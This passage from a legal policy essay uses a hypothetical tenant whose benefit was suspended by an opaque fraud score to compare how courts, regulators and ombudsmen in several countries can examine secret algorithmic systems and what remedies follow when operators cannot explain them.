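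The Wiesbaden administrative court reached a more detailed compromise on 19 November 2025. As PPC Land reports, a bank had refused someone a €5,000 loan in 2018 because it treated their SCHUFA score of 85.96% as a sign of high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The court held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, explain why they help to predict default, and rank them by their influence on the score. SCHUFA must also explain how changes in the data would alter the result, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court permitted an appeal against its ruling.

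In 2020 the regional data protection commissioner accepted SCHUFA's argument that it could keep the weights secret. The court later ordered the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA, seven years after the applicant first complained. A regulator can let an operator keep too much secret, so the person affected needs a way to challenge its decision.

Other German judges have protected more information from disclosure. In one judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the court treated a score's parameters and weights as trade secrets. In another from the same database, the court found no automated decision and added that the agency could keep its algorithm secret in any case. Both cases had reached appeal courts by October 2025, so the lower courts may have decided them before the EU ruling.

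Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right in another way on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic because such scores can lead companies to refuse customers. The higher court held that a possible effect was not enough, and annulled the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man or how it had affected him.

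Ms A can point to a particular decision, the suspension of her benefit, but she would have to show that her score largely determined it. A tenant whom the software scored but did not flag could not demand an explanation. This is another reason to give reviewing bodies powers that do not depend on any individual's right to an explanation.

### Brazil's audit rule

Under Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018, people can ask for clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind a solely automated decision. The organisation may withhold commercial and industrial secrets. If it refuses on that ground, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

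This would test Ms A's suspicion about her country of birth better than the EU procedure, because the authority would examine what the software does instead of only deciding what she may read. But an authority auditing for discrimination would not look for the wrong address in her file. The authority can also choose not to audit, and then no outsider checks whether the company's refusal hides anything.

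The two approaches would work well together. An operator that claims secrecy would have to hand over the material, as in the EU, and the authority could then test the system for any error relevant to the decision, whether or not the error involved discrimination.

### Source code under a protective order

American courts can let the other side examine secret material under a protective order, which restricts who may see it and how they may use it. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, concerned a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Prosecutors used TrueAllele, the DNA program also at issue in the *Wakefield* case described earlier, to link Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers wanted the program's source code and development records so they could challenge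 its reliability before the judge admitted the evidence. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, regarded the code as a trade secret.

The prosecutors and the company offered an inspection, but on terms that made it nearly useless. The defence expert could look at the code on a computer they provided, under supervision, and take notes only by hand. The defence would need $3 million of insurance and would be automatically liable for $1 million if it breached the terms. The code has about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The defence expert wanted to run the code as well as read it.

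The appeal judges ordered access and told the trial judge to write a protective order with workable terms. They pointed to a model order from a federal court in California that handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes. The model order allows experts to print parts of the code and contains no automatic financial penalty, although people who break a court order can still be punished for contempt.

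A defendant has to show a particular need for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including whether expert evidence supports it; how specific the request is; how an order could protect the company; and anything else relevant. Pickett met this standard. The prosecutors relied on published studies of the program, but the company's co-founder had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones, and none of them showed whether the code did what its makers intended.

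The judges also relied on reports of errors that source-code reviews had found in similar software. The developers of one such program, STRmix (2021), replied that some statements about it in the case were incorrect. In a later murder case, New Jersey prosecutors denied that a code review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix, and in March 2025 the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude the STRmix evidence. A review can also clear software, which gives a company with a sound product another reason to allow one.

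Ms A risks losing her home rather than her freedom, so a court might be less willing to give her lawyers the code. She also needs the code less, because an expert could answer most of her questions by running test files.

### Ways to review secret material

| Method | How it could work in Ms A's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed inspection | A judge or ombudsman reads the company's test reports, which stay out of the public file | The reader may miss technical gaps |
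| Bound expert | A statistician promises confidentiality, examines the model and reports only conclusions | Everyone depends on one person's judgement |
| Secure test room | Examiners run Ms A's file and others on an isolated computer and take away only approved results | The operator may restrict the tools they need |
| Redacted summary | Ms A receives the findings without the formula or other tenants' details | The summary may leave out too much |

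A body can combine these methods. An expert could test the model in a secure room, give the ombudsman a full report and prepare a shorter one for Ms A.

The reviewing body should set the conditions for an inspection, because an operator could impose conditions that make it worthless. In the New Jersey case, the defence expert needed to use software, keep proper notes and consult specialists in biology and statistics. The expert also doubted that anyone in the field would accept automatic liability. A fine for deliberate or careless leaks would protect the company without deterring competent examiners. If the operator wants passages removed from a summary, it should have to justify each one.

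### Evidence that a party cannot see

Confidential review may mean that someone decides Ms A's case partly on material she has never seen. This is unfair to her and can also lead to mistakes. An expert reading her file in a secure room would see a missed rent payment and have no reason to doubt it, but Ms A would know at once that it belonged to the previous tenant.

The unfairness is greatest if the city uses the score as evidence that she committed fraud. It should then disclose enough for her to respond, or stop relying on the score. An equality body that tests the model for bias is not accusing her of anything, so she has less need to see the details of its tests. But if the body finds no bias, she may lose a discrimination claim because of tests she cannot examine.

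German administrative courts avoid giving one side an advantage by having a separate panel decide whether an authority may withhold documents. If the panel agrees, the judges hearing the case don't see the documents either, so they may have to decide without the most important evidence. In a decision on the legal database Omnilex (2020), a federal court held that an authority can withhold even file names and sizes if someone could infer the secret from them.

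The EU's Trade Secrets Directive offers a better model. When a court restricts access to documents or hearings, it must still give access to at least one person from each party and their lawyers. The rule covers lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, so Ms A cannot rely on it directly. But if opposing companies in such a lawsuit can share secrets on these terms, a city can share them with a benefit claimant's representative.

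Ms A should always receive her own data and an explanation of how they affected her score. If other material has to stay secret, the reviewing body should tell her what it examined, which tests it ran and what it found. She, or a representative bound to secrecy, should be able to question the expert before the body decides. If she still cannot respond properly to a piece of evidence, the body should not use it against her.

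### When the city does not have the information

A city cannot disclose information that its supplier never gave it. In *Bridges* (2020), for example, a court found that South Wales Police could not check facial recognition software for bias because the manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data. Ms A's city may have bought only the scores, under a contract that describes everything else as confidential.

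Confidentiality terms in a city's contract with a company do not override a court order or a regulator's legal demand. But a cautious city lawyer might refuse an ombudsman's informal request, or delay the answer, for fear that the company will sue. Legislators could prevent this by making such terms unenforceable against reviewing bodies.

Sometimes the person affected can ask the supplier directly. CK's claim was against the credit agency, not the phone company. In a 2025 decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the Austrian data protection authority likewise found that a credit agency had itself broken the rules on automated decisions by calculating a person's score and passing it on. If the score in Ms A's case is itself a decision, she could demand an explanation from the company whatever its contract with the city says. If the caseworker made a real decision, the contract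 matters more.

The contract should already require the company to preserve each version of the model and give the city its test results. To prevent disputes about secrecy, it should add that:

- the city may pass any material to a reviewing body without the company's consent
- the company must answer a reviewing body's questions directly and provide a working test copy
- the company must identify its trade secrets when it signs, with reasons, so that it cannot later claim secrecy for everything
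- the company must obtain the same commitments from its own suppliers, such as the developer of a language model it uses
- these duties continue after the contract ends, and an independent custodian holds a copy of the model in case the company goes bankrupt

The custodian protects Ms A against an ordinary business failure. Without a custodian, a dispute lasting several years could end with a court ordering access to software that no longer exists.

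A city has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still choose another supplier. Once its staff depend on the software, the supplier can charge heavily for access or refuse to change the contract. A small city may never have much influence on its own, but if 40 cities agreed on the same terms before buying, the supplier would have to accept them or lose all 40 customers.

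## What follows when no adequate explanation is given

Even with a clear legal power, the ombudsman may not get an adequate explanation of Ms A's score. The city may refuse, answer months late or send an account that tests show to be false. It may have lost the records. Or it may hand over everything it has and admit that nobody, including the company's engineers, knows why the model gave her 66.

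A fine or a court order pressures the operator to answer, while other remedies let a reviewing body reach a result without an answer. If the body draws an adverse inference, it treats the failure to answer as evidence against the operator. If it shifts the burden of proof, the operator loses unless it shows that it acted lawfully. A court can also annul the decision about Ms A, or stop the city from using the software on anyone.

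| What went wrong | Remedies that fit | Remedy that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| The operator refuses | A court order with daily penalties, then an adverse inference | A single fine, which may cost less than disclosure |
| It answers late | Restoring Ms A's payments until it answers | A fine alone, which does not pay her rent |
| It answers falsely | A fine, and a fresh look at every decision that relied on the answer | An order to explain again, without tests |
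| The records are missing | Annulment; an adverse inference if someone destroyed them on purpose | An order to produce them |
| Nobody understands the model | A shifted burden of proof; suspension of the system if the operator cannot meet it | A fine for failing to explain |

### Refusals

When an operator has the material, the natural first step is a court order to produce it. If the operator disobeys, the court has to decide without the material. An English court faced this problem in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the shop kept them. The jury could not value stones it had never seen, so the Chief Justice told it to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

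The inference is reasonable because people with harmless evidence usually produce it. Suppose an equality body thinks there is a 30% chance that the city's software discriminates. It also estimates that 80% of operators with damaging records would refuse to disclose them, compared with 20% of operators with harmless ones, who might simply want to protect their trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance of discrimination rises to:

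0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

If the body offers to review the material in confidence, fewer honest operators have a reason to refuse. If only 5% of honest operators still refuse, the same calculation puts the chance that the model is unfair at 87%. But if fair and unfair models are equally hard to explain, an operator's inability to explain its model leaves that chance at 30%. A court won't know the real percentages, but it can still ask whether an innocent operator would probably have behaved the same way. If so, it should not draw the inference.

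The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a national court can count a complete refusal to disclose information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without giving reasons, and she asked to see the file of whoever it had hired. The court held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But besides the refusal, the national court could consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had never invited her to an interview.

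Under *Meister*, an employer's refusal to disclose the file can support an inference of discrimination only alongside other evidence. This is fair to the employer, but an applicant with no other evidence gets neither the file nor the inference. A reviewing body with its own right to the file would solve this problem.

A government's refusal to explain a decision can have more serious consequences for it, because a state that interferes with people's privacy has to justify doing so. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined data from several public agencies, to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the legislation behind it. The government would not reveal the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour.

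In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check the government's description of SyRI or whether its safeguards against discrimination were adequate. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government lost because it had withheld the information needed to justify the intrusion, and the court declared the legislation not binding. The ruling protected everyone whose data SyRI might have processed, whereas an adverse inference in one tenant's case would have protected only that tenant.

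### Late and false answers

A late answer may still be a good one, so it would make little sense to treat the delay as proof of discrimination. The harm comes from the wait, because Ms A may lose her home if she receives nothing in the meantime, even if she was entitled to the benefit. A court should therefore be able to restore her payments once the city misses a deadline. If the city turns out to be right, it will have paid a few months of benefit that it may be able to recover.

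A false answer is more serious than silence because people may act on it. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, an operator that gives the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Since a standard explanation method can mislead even the engineers who use it, the body should let the operator correct the answer before deciding on a penalty. The correction does not undo decisions others have already based on the false answer, so if a tribunal rejected another tenant's appeal because the company had said that country of birth made no difference, that tenant should get a new hearing.

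### Missing records

An order to produce records achieves nothing if the records no longer exist. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. If the party was careless, the judge can only order steps that make up for the harm to the other side.

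That distinction follows the same logic as the calculation above. A city that overwrites every old address in its database, whether or not the tenant has complained, is as likely to lose helpful records as damaging ones. Operators can also lose records without noticing. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a bug at the court service of England and Wales that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

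But Ms A should not need to prove that the city meant to destroy anything. A public authority has to be able to show that it decided lawfully, and the city can't do that without the data it used. The better remedy is to annul the suspension, which can be done without accusing the city of dishonesty.

Annulling the decision should not by itself entitle Ms A to housing benefit, because the missing record does not show that she qualifies, and her income may be too high. The city should be free to examine her tenancy and income again, as long as it does not rely on the score. If it has lost the records of thousands of decisions, a court or regulator should also stop it using the software until it can keep proper records.

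### Systems that nobody understands

A person who alleges discrimination normally bears the burden of proof, so they lose if the evidence is inconclusive. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice shifted that burden to an employer whose workers could not understand its pay system.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for factors such as flexibility, training and length of service. Workers knew what they received but not how much each factor had contributed. Their union produced figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Danfoss could do this by showing,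 for example, that the training it rewarded was important for the work.

Ms A's equality body could likewise argue that the software flags 12% of foreign-born tenants and 8% of others, and that the city should have to justify the difference because nobody can explain it. EU discrimination law now has a general version of this rule, under which facts that suggest discrimination shift the burden of proof to the other side. Whoever brings the case still needs those facts. Danfoss's workers had a union that could collect pay figures, while tenants have no way of counting the people a fraud score flags.

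The EU's Pay Transparency Directive has since dealt with part of this problem for wages. Member states had to put it into national law by June 2026. Under the directive, an employer that has neglected its duties to disclose pay information must prove that it did not discriminate, and the worker does not have to show a pay gap first. The only exception is a breach that was clearly unintentional and minor. Legislators could apply the same rule to a city that must compare its software's results between groups but never does.

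In Ms A's case, the city might reply that it wanted to make this comparison but the company would not help. The English Court of Appeal rejected a similar excuse in *Bridges* (2020), the facial recognition case mentioned earlier. South Wales Police had scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in a shopping street and at a protest. The judges found the software maker's secrecy about its training data understandable, but held that the police had their own duty to consider equality and could not delegate it. The force should have tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent tests, that the software was not unacceptably biased by race or sex, and having officers check each match was not enough.

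Even when a body cannot show what an opaque model does, it can often show that the operator failed to check. Bridges won without proving that the software was biased, because the police had breached their duty by not finding out whether it was. The court declared the use of the technology unlawful but did not ban it permanently.

The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed a more general rule in *Human Rights and Technology* (2021). It would apply to courts, regulators, oversight bodies and dispute resolution bodies that can already order an organisation to produce information. The organisation would have to comply even if its use of AI or another technology made that difficult. If the organisation failed to comply because of the technology, the body could consider drawing an adverse inference about the decision-making process or related matters. Parliament has not adopted the proposal.

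Under the commission's wording, the body decides which inference is fair. If the city can't say how its software treats different groups, the body can safely infer that the city never checked, because otherwise it would have results to show. The body can't infer from this alone that the software discriminates. The commission's 2019 discussion paper had gone further, proposing that where decisions could infringe human rights, organisations should not deploy systems that cannot give reasonable explanations. That rule would have excluded some opaque systems that tests show to be fair.

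### Three European directives on evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats a refusal differently from an explanation that is too complex to use. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, including software. Suppose the software in a heating system causes a fire in Ms A's flat, and she sues the manufacturer:

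1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the manufacturer discloses it, but the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she only has to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the fire. The court then presumes what she could not prove.
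4. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

According to the directive's preamble, a claimant would not need to explain how the AI works or why it makes her case hard to prove. It is sensible to treat a refusal to disclose information separately from technical complexity, because a manufacturer that refuses gives the court a reason for suspicion, while one that hands over a complicated model may be entirely honest.

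These rules would probably not help Ms A with her fraud score. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Lost income and discrimination do not qualify by themselves.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through platforms such as Uber. A worker can obtain an explanation of any decision an automated system takes or supports. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Courts and authorities can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

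The directive contains no presumption that a suspension was wrong if the platform fails to explain it. It does contain a presumption that people whose work a platform directs and controls are its employees, but that concerns their contracts, not the software. A driver who receives no explanation has to rely on national rules about evidence or on whatever penalties the member state has set.

The AI Liability Directive would have come closest to addressing Ms A's problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people claim compensation when someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. A court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care. A second presumption would have helped claimants link such a breach to what the system had done. The proposal could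 have covered discrimination where national law allows compensation for it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A claimant can now rely on an EU presumption if defective software causes a fire that destroys her flat, but not if she loses the flat because the software wrongly labelled her a likely fraudster.

### The English presumption that computers work

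English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The person challenging the computer has to find that evidence, which is usually held by whoever runs the system.

The law was stricter under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Commission wrongly based its advice on simple breath-alcohol devices. A technician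 can check such a device with a gas sample of known alcohol content, but no comparable check exists for a national accounting network.

The Post Office's Horizon software, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

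The presumption contributed to these convictions less directly than people often suggest. It meant that prosecutors did not have to begin by proving that Horizon worked, but Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* mentions no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster. Seema Misra's lawyers argued in 2010 that she could not have a fair trial without more information about Horizon's errors. The trial went ahead, and she received a 15-month prison sentence. When the Court of Appeal cleared her and 38 others in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, leaving defendants to show that the software was wrong.

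A computer that nearly always works can still be wrong in a large share of disputed cases. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, and one set of accounts in 10,000 contains a false shortfall, which makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 sub-postmasters have shortfalls that year because they stole money, half of those with shortfalls are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A court that presumes the computer was working relies on that overall accuracy, but it needs to know what share of the shortfalls are false.

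The Post Office also had an earlier accounting program, Capture. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that when he first raised the problem, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture. Campaigners and others who came forward pieced together how the program worked. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Presuming that the computer worked is particularly unfair here because it benefits the organisation that failed to keep the records.

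Reform has moved slowly. The ministry asked for evidence from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament records. The reform group JUSTICE supported her proposal in a briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Opponents usually object that prosecutors would have to prove that every speed camera and phone record was working, which would delay trials.

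A revised amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, largely met that objection. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would have had to prove reliability only when there was a real dispute. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, cited a letter from the minister about countries with stricter rules, such as Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. On 10 March Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules.

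The rules under discussion are much weaker. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, although the revised amendment would not have required that. According to the committee's agenda, the draft is only meant to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for hearsay, which covers statements made outside court. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left both the hearsay rules and the presumption in place.

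Baroness Kidron asked during the March debate how people could contest a computer error without proper access to the system. Neither abolishing the presumption nor adopting the committee's draft would fully solve this problem. If prosecutors had to prove that Horizon was reliable, a defendant would still need its error records to test their proof.

The US federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) drafted Rule 707 for software that does the work of an expert. The rule would hold the software's output to the same standard as expert testimony when no expert witness presents it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt, which avoids the breath-test mistake. In May 2026 the committee held the proposal back for further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

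If Ms A's city prosecuted her for fraud, proof that its computer worked properly would establish very little, because the software could calculate 66 as its designers intended and still be a poor guide to whether she had lied.

### Useful but opaque systems

Opaque software can be better than the method it replaces. If the city's score finds more fraud than its caseworkers do, and sends fewer innocent people for investigation, a court that rules against the city for failing to explain the score may push it back to a worse method. People accept this argument in medicine. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it did.

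The comparison with medicine supports a duty to test. If the burden of proof shifts to an operator that cannot explain its model, the operator can meet it with good results from independent tests. After *Bridges*, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test a newer version of the facial recognition software. In 2023 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in wrong matches between ethnic groups at the setting it recommended, but more wrong matches for Black people at lower settings. The police learned from these results which settings to avoid, without anyone having to explain how the software recognised a face.

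Shifting the burden of proof too easily would put fair systems under suspicion. If an equality body compares 20 unrelated pairs of groups and flags any difference significant at the 5% level, fair software has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The body should therefore choose its comparisons in advance, or require stronger evidence when it makes many.

However, test results about thousands of tenants cannot justify stopping one tenant's benefit. An accurate score might be a good reason to look at Ms A's file, but the city should need evidence about her actual tenancy, income or household before it suspends her payments. If it has that evidence, it can defend the suspension in court even though nobody can explain the score, as long as it selected her lawfully. Without that evidence, the city should lose, whether it selected her because of a score or a caseworker's hunch.

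For the same reason, a court or regulator can sometimes restrict an opaque system instead of switching it off. At first, it can forbid the city to suspend anyone's benefit because of a score, but let it use scores to decide which files to read. If the city cannot show within, say, three months that the software selects people fairly, the city should have to stop using it for selection too. In Ms A's city, tests have already shown that being born abroad can push a tenant over the threshold, so the company would have to correct the model before the city used it again.

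## One disputed decision under six legal regimes

Suppose Ms A's benefit stopped in March 2026 and had not resumed by December. Different institutions could find out about her score, and could learn different amounts, depending on whether she lived in Ireland, England, Australia, Canada, Brazil or the US state of Colorado.

Cities do not pay housing benefit in every country. In Australia, a federal agency pays rent assistance, so it takes the city's place in this comparison. In the US, a local housing authority usually runs the federal voucher scheme that helps poorer tenants with their rent.

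### Ireland, England, Australia and Brazil

In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission would be the best body to start with. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand information from both the city and the company, and audit the software. Irish law caps its fines on public bodies at €1 million, far below the maximum for the company. Ireland's human rights commission could also request documents under Article 77 of the AI Act, but most of those documents are not yet legally required.

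In England, the local government ombudsman could take the case. The ombudsman has the High Court's powers to obtain documents and question witnesses, including the company's staff, and can ask that court to punish a refusal as contempt. The law does not mention running test files. The ICO comes closer to having that power, since it can require the city to let ICO staff watch the software process personal data. If Ms A went to court instead, the duty of candour would bind the city but not normally the company.

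In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate with or without a complaint. It could also send a formal notice, a power it never used over Robodebt, to anyone with relevant information, including the company even if it did not count as a contractor. Ms A could ask for an internal review of the suspension and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can make the decision again.

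Brazil allows audits of software after a refusal on grounds of secrecy, but only for decisions that are solely automated, so the caseworker's signature might rule out an audit. Public prosecutors, who are independent of the government and can sue on behalf of groups, could act sooner. A 1985 law on such lawsuits lets them open an inquiry and demand documents from public bodies and companies. Withholding technical data they need to sue is a crime punishable by one to three years in prison. If another law makes the material secret, they can sue without it and the judge can obtain it. But they would normally need some sign that the score harms many tenants, not only Ms A.

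### Canada

Canada was one of the first countries to write detailed rules for its own government's software. The federal Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, so a caseworker's signature does not exempt a decision.

Before using a system, a federal department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. This questionnaire places the system at one of four levels, depending partly on how seriously it could affect people and whether the effects are reversible. The department's duties increase with the level, and at the two highest levels a person has to make the final decision. When a decision denies someone a benefit, the explanation should cover the software's role and the main factors behind the result.

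The directive also requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it if an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. The department must also keep the right to authorise outsiders to examine the software.

But the directive would not help Ms A, because it binds federal departments, and Canadian housing benefits usually come from provinces and cities. It is also an internal policy, so the right to test the software belongs to the department. An outside investigator would have to rely on a statute or persuade the department to test it. A department that ignores the directive answers to the Treasury Board, not to an independent regulator.

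The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has statutory powers to investigate federal departments under the Privacy Act and many businesses under a separate law, PIPEDA. Under both, the commissioner can open a case without a complaint, enter offices, summon witnesses and compel them to produce documents. The Privacy Act requires departments to take all reasonable steps to use accurate data in decisions about people, so the commissioner could investigate a wrong address like the one in Ms A's file. Neither law expressly allows the commissioner to test software, and the commissioner can only recommend changes. The maximum fine for obstructing an investigation of a department is C$1,000.

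Federal and provincial bodies also divide responsibility for handling discrimination complaints. The Canadian Human Rights Commission handles complaints about federal departments and federally regulated businesses, such as banks. Its investigators can search premises with a warrant and require people there to produce documents. The commission can refer a complaint to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which can compel evidence, order an organisation to stop discriminating and award compensation.

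If Ms A lived in Ontario, she would apply directly to the province's human rights tribunal. If a party asks, the tribunal can appoint someone to gather evidence, which would help a tenant who suspects a pattern but has only her own file. The Ontario Human Rights Commission can hold a wider inquiry.

The Ontario Ombudsman could probably act faster than either. The office covers the province's municipalities except Toronto, which has its own ombudsman. It can investigate on its own initiative, demand documents from the city and question under oath anyone with relevant information, including the company's engineers. Its power to demand documents is directed at public bodies, so it might have to get the company's test results by questioning the people who ran the tests.

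Canadian courts can also rule against a government for failing to check a score. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged psychological tests that the federal prison service used to predict reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tests worked for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information, because it had known of the concern for years without investigating it. As in the British facial recognition case, *Bridges*, the claimant won on this point without proving that the tool was biased.

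### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) first postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

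The new Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so it does not cover a suspension in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Act's start. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date.

Even if the housing authority suspended Ms A's benefit in January 2027, the Act might not cover her case. The Act applies to public benefits, and a suspension restricts her access to one. But it excludes activities relating to "technologies used for fraud prevention", including controls required by law. The more natural reading is that legally required controls are one example of what is excluded, so her score would be excluded too. Ms A could argue that the exclusion covers only fraud controls that some law requires. It is also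 unclear whether a public authority is "a person doing business in Colorado", as the Act requires of a deployer. Covering public benefits would make little sense if no public authority could be a deployer, though the legislators may have been thinking of private contractors.

The caseworker's signature would be less of an obstacle under the Act, which applies if a score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the attorney general's draft rules presume this when the decision-maker has seen the score and the decision agrees with it.

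If the Act did apply, the deployer would have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. Ms A could then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of data it used. She could have wrong data corrected, though not the score itself, and could request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". She could not sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this limit and the exemptions for many organisations likely to use such software.

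Under the 2024 law, the attorney general could have required a developer to hand over its documentation within 90 days, and the public could not have obtained that material through a records request. The Act that replaced it contains no such power. It also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so there may be fewer documents to ask for.

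The office can still use its general powers against deceptive trade practices, because the Act counts violations of its own rules as such practices. Once the office has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, Public.Law's *Section 6-1-107* allows it to require a statement under oath, examine and copy records, and get a court order to impound property. Some of the section's wording is about selling and advertising property, which fits a company that sells scores better than an authority that uses them. The office could argue that its right to examine "any property or sample thereof" lets it test a copy of the software, but the company would probably object.

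The office can also issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. If a recipient refuses, the office can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, as it did in its application against a law firm that it had subpoenaed in October 2016 (Colorado Attorney General, 2024). Each violation of the Act can cost an operator up to $20,000. Until 2030, operators normally get 60 days to correct a violation first, but not if they break the Act knowingly or repeatedly.

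The legislature expected little enforcement work and gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would require less than half of one full-time post. The US Chamber of Commerce reports that the attorney general intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but complains that this promise is not binding (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The stated focus makes an investigation of a single mistaken suspension like Ms A's unlikely.

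Older law is more useful to her in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before an authority ends their benefits. If Ms A has a federal housing voucher, she can ask to see any document directly relevant to such a hearing, and the housing authority may not rely on a requested document that it does not show her. The hearing officer is less independent than a judge because the housing authority chooses the officer, but Ms A could get her payments back without anyone explaining the score.

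### The comparison

For each regime, the table shows which body could probably get evidence about the score soonest. The Colorado row assumes that the Act covers the score.

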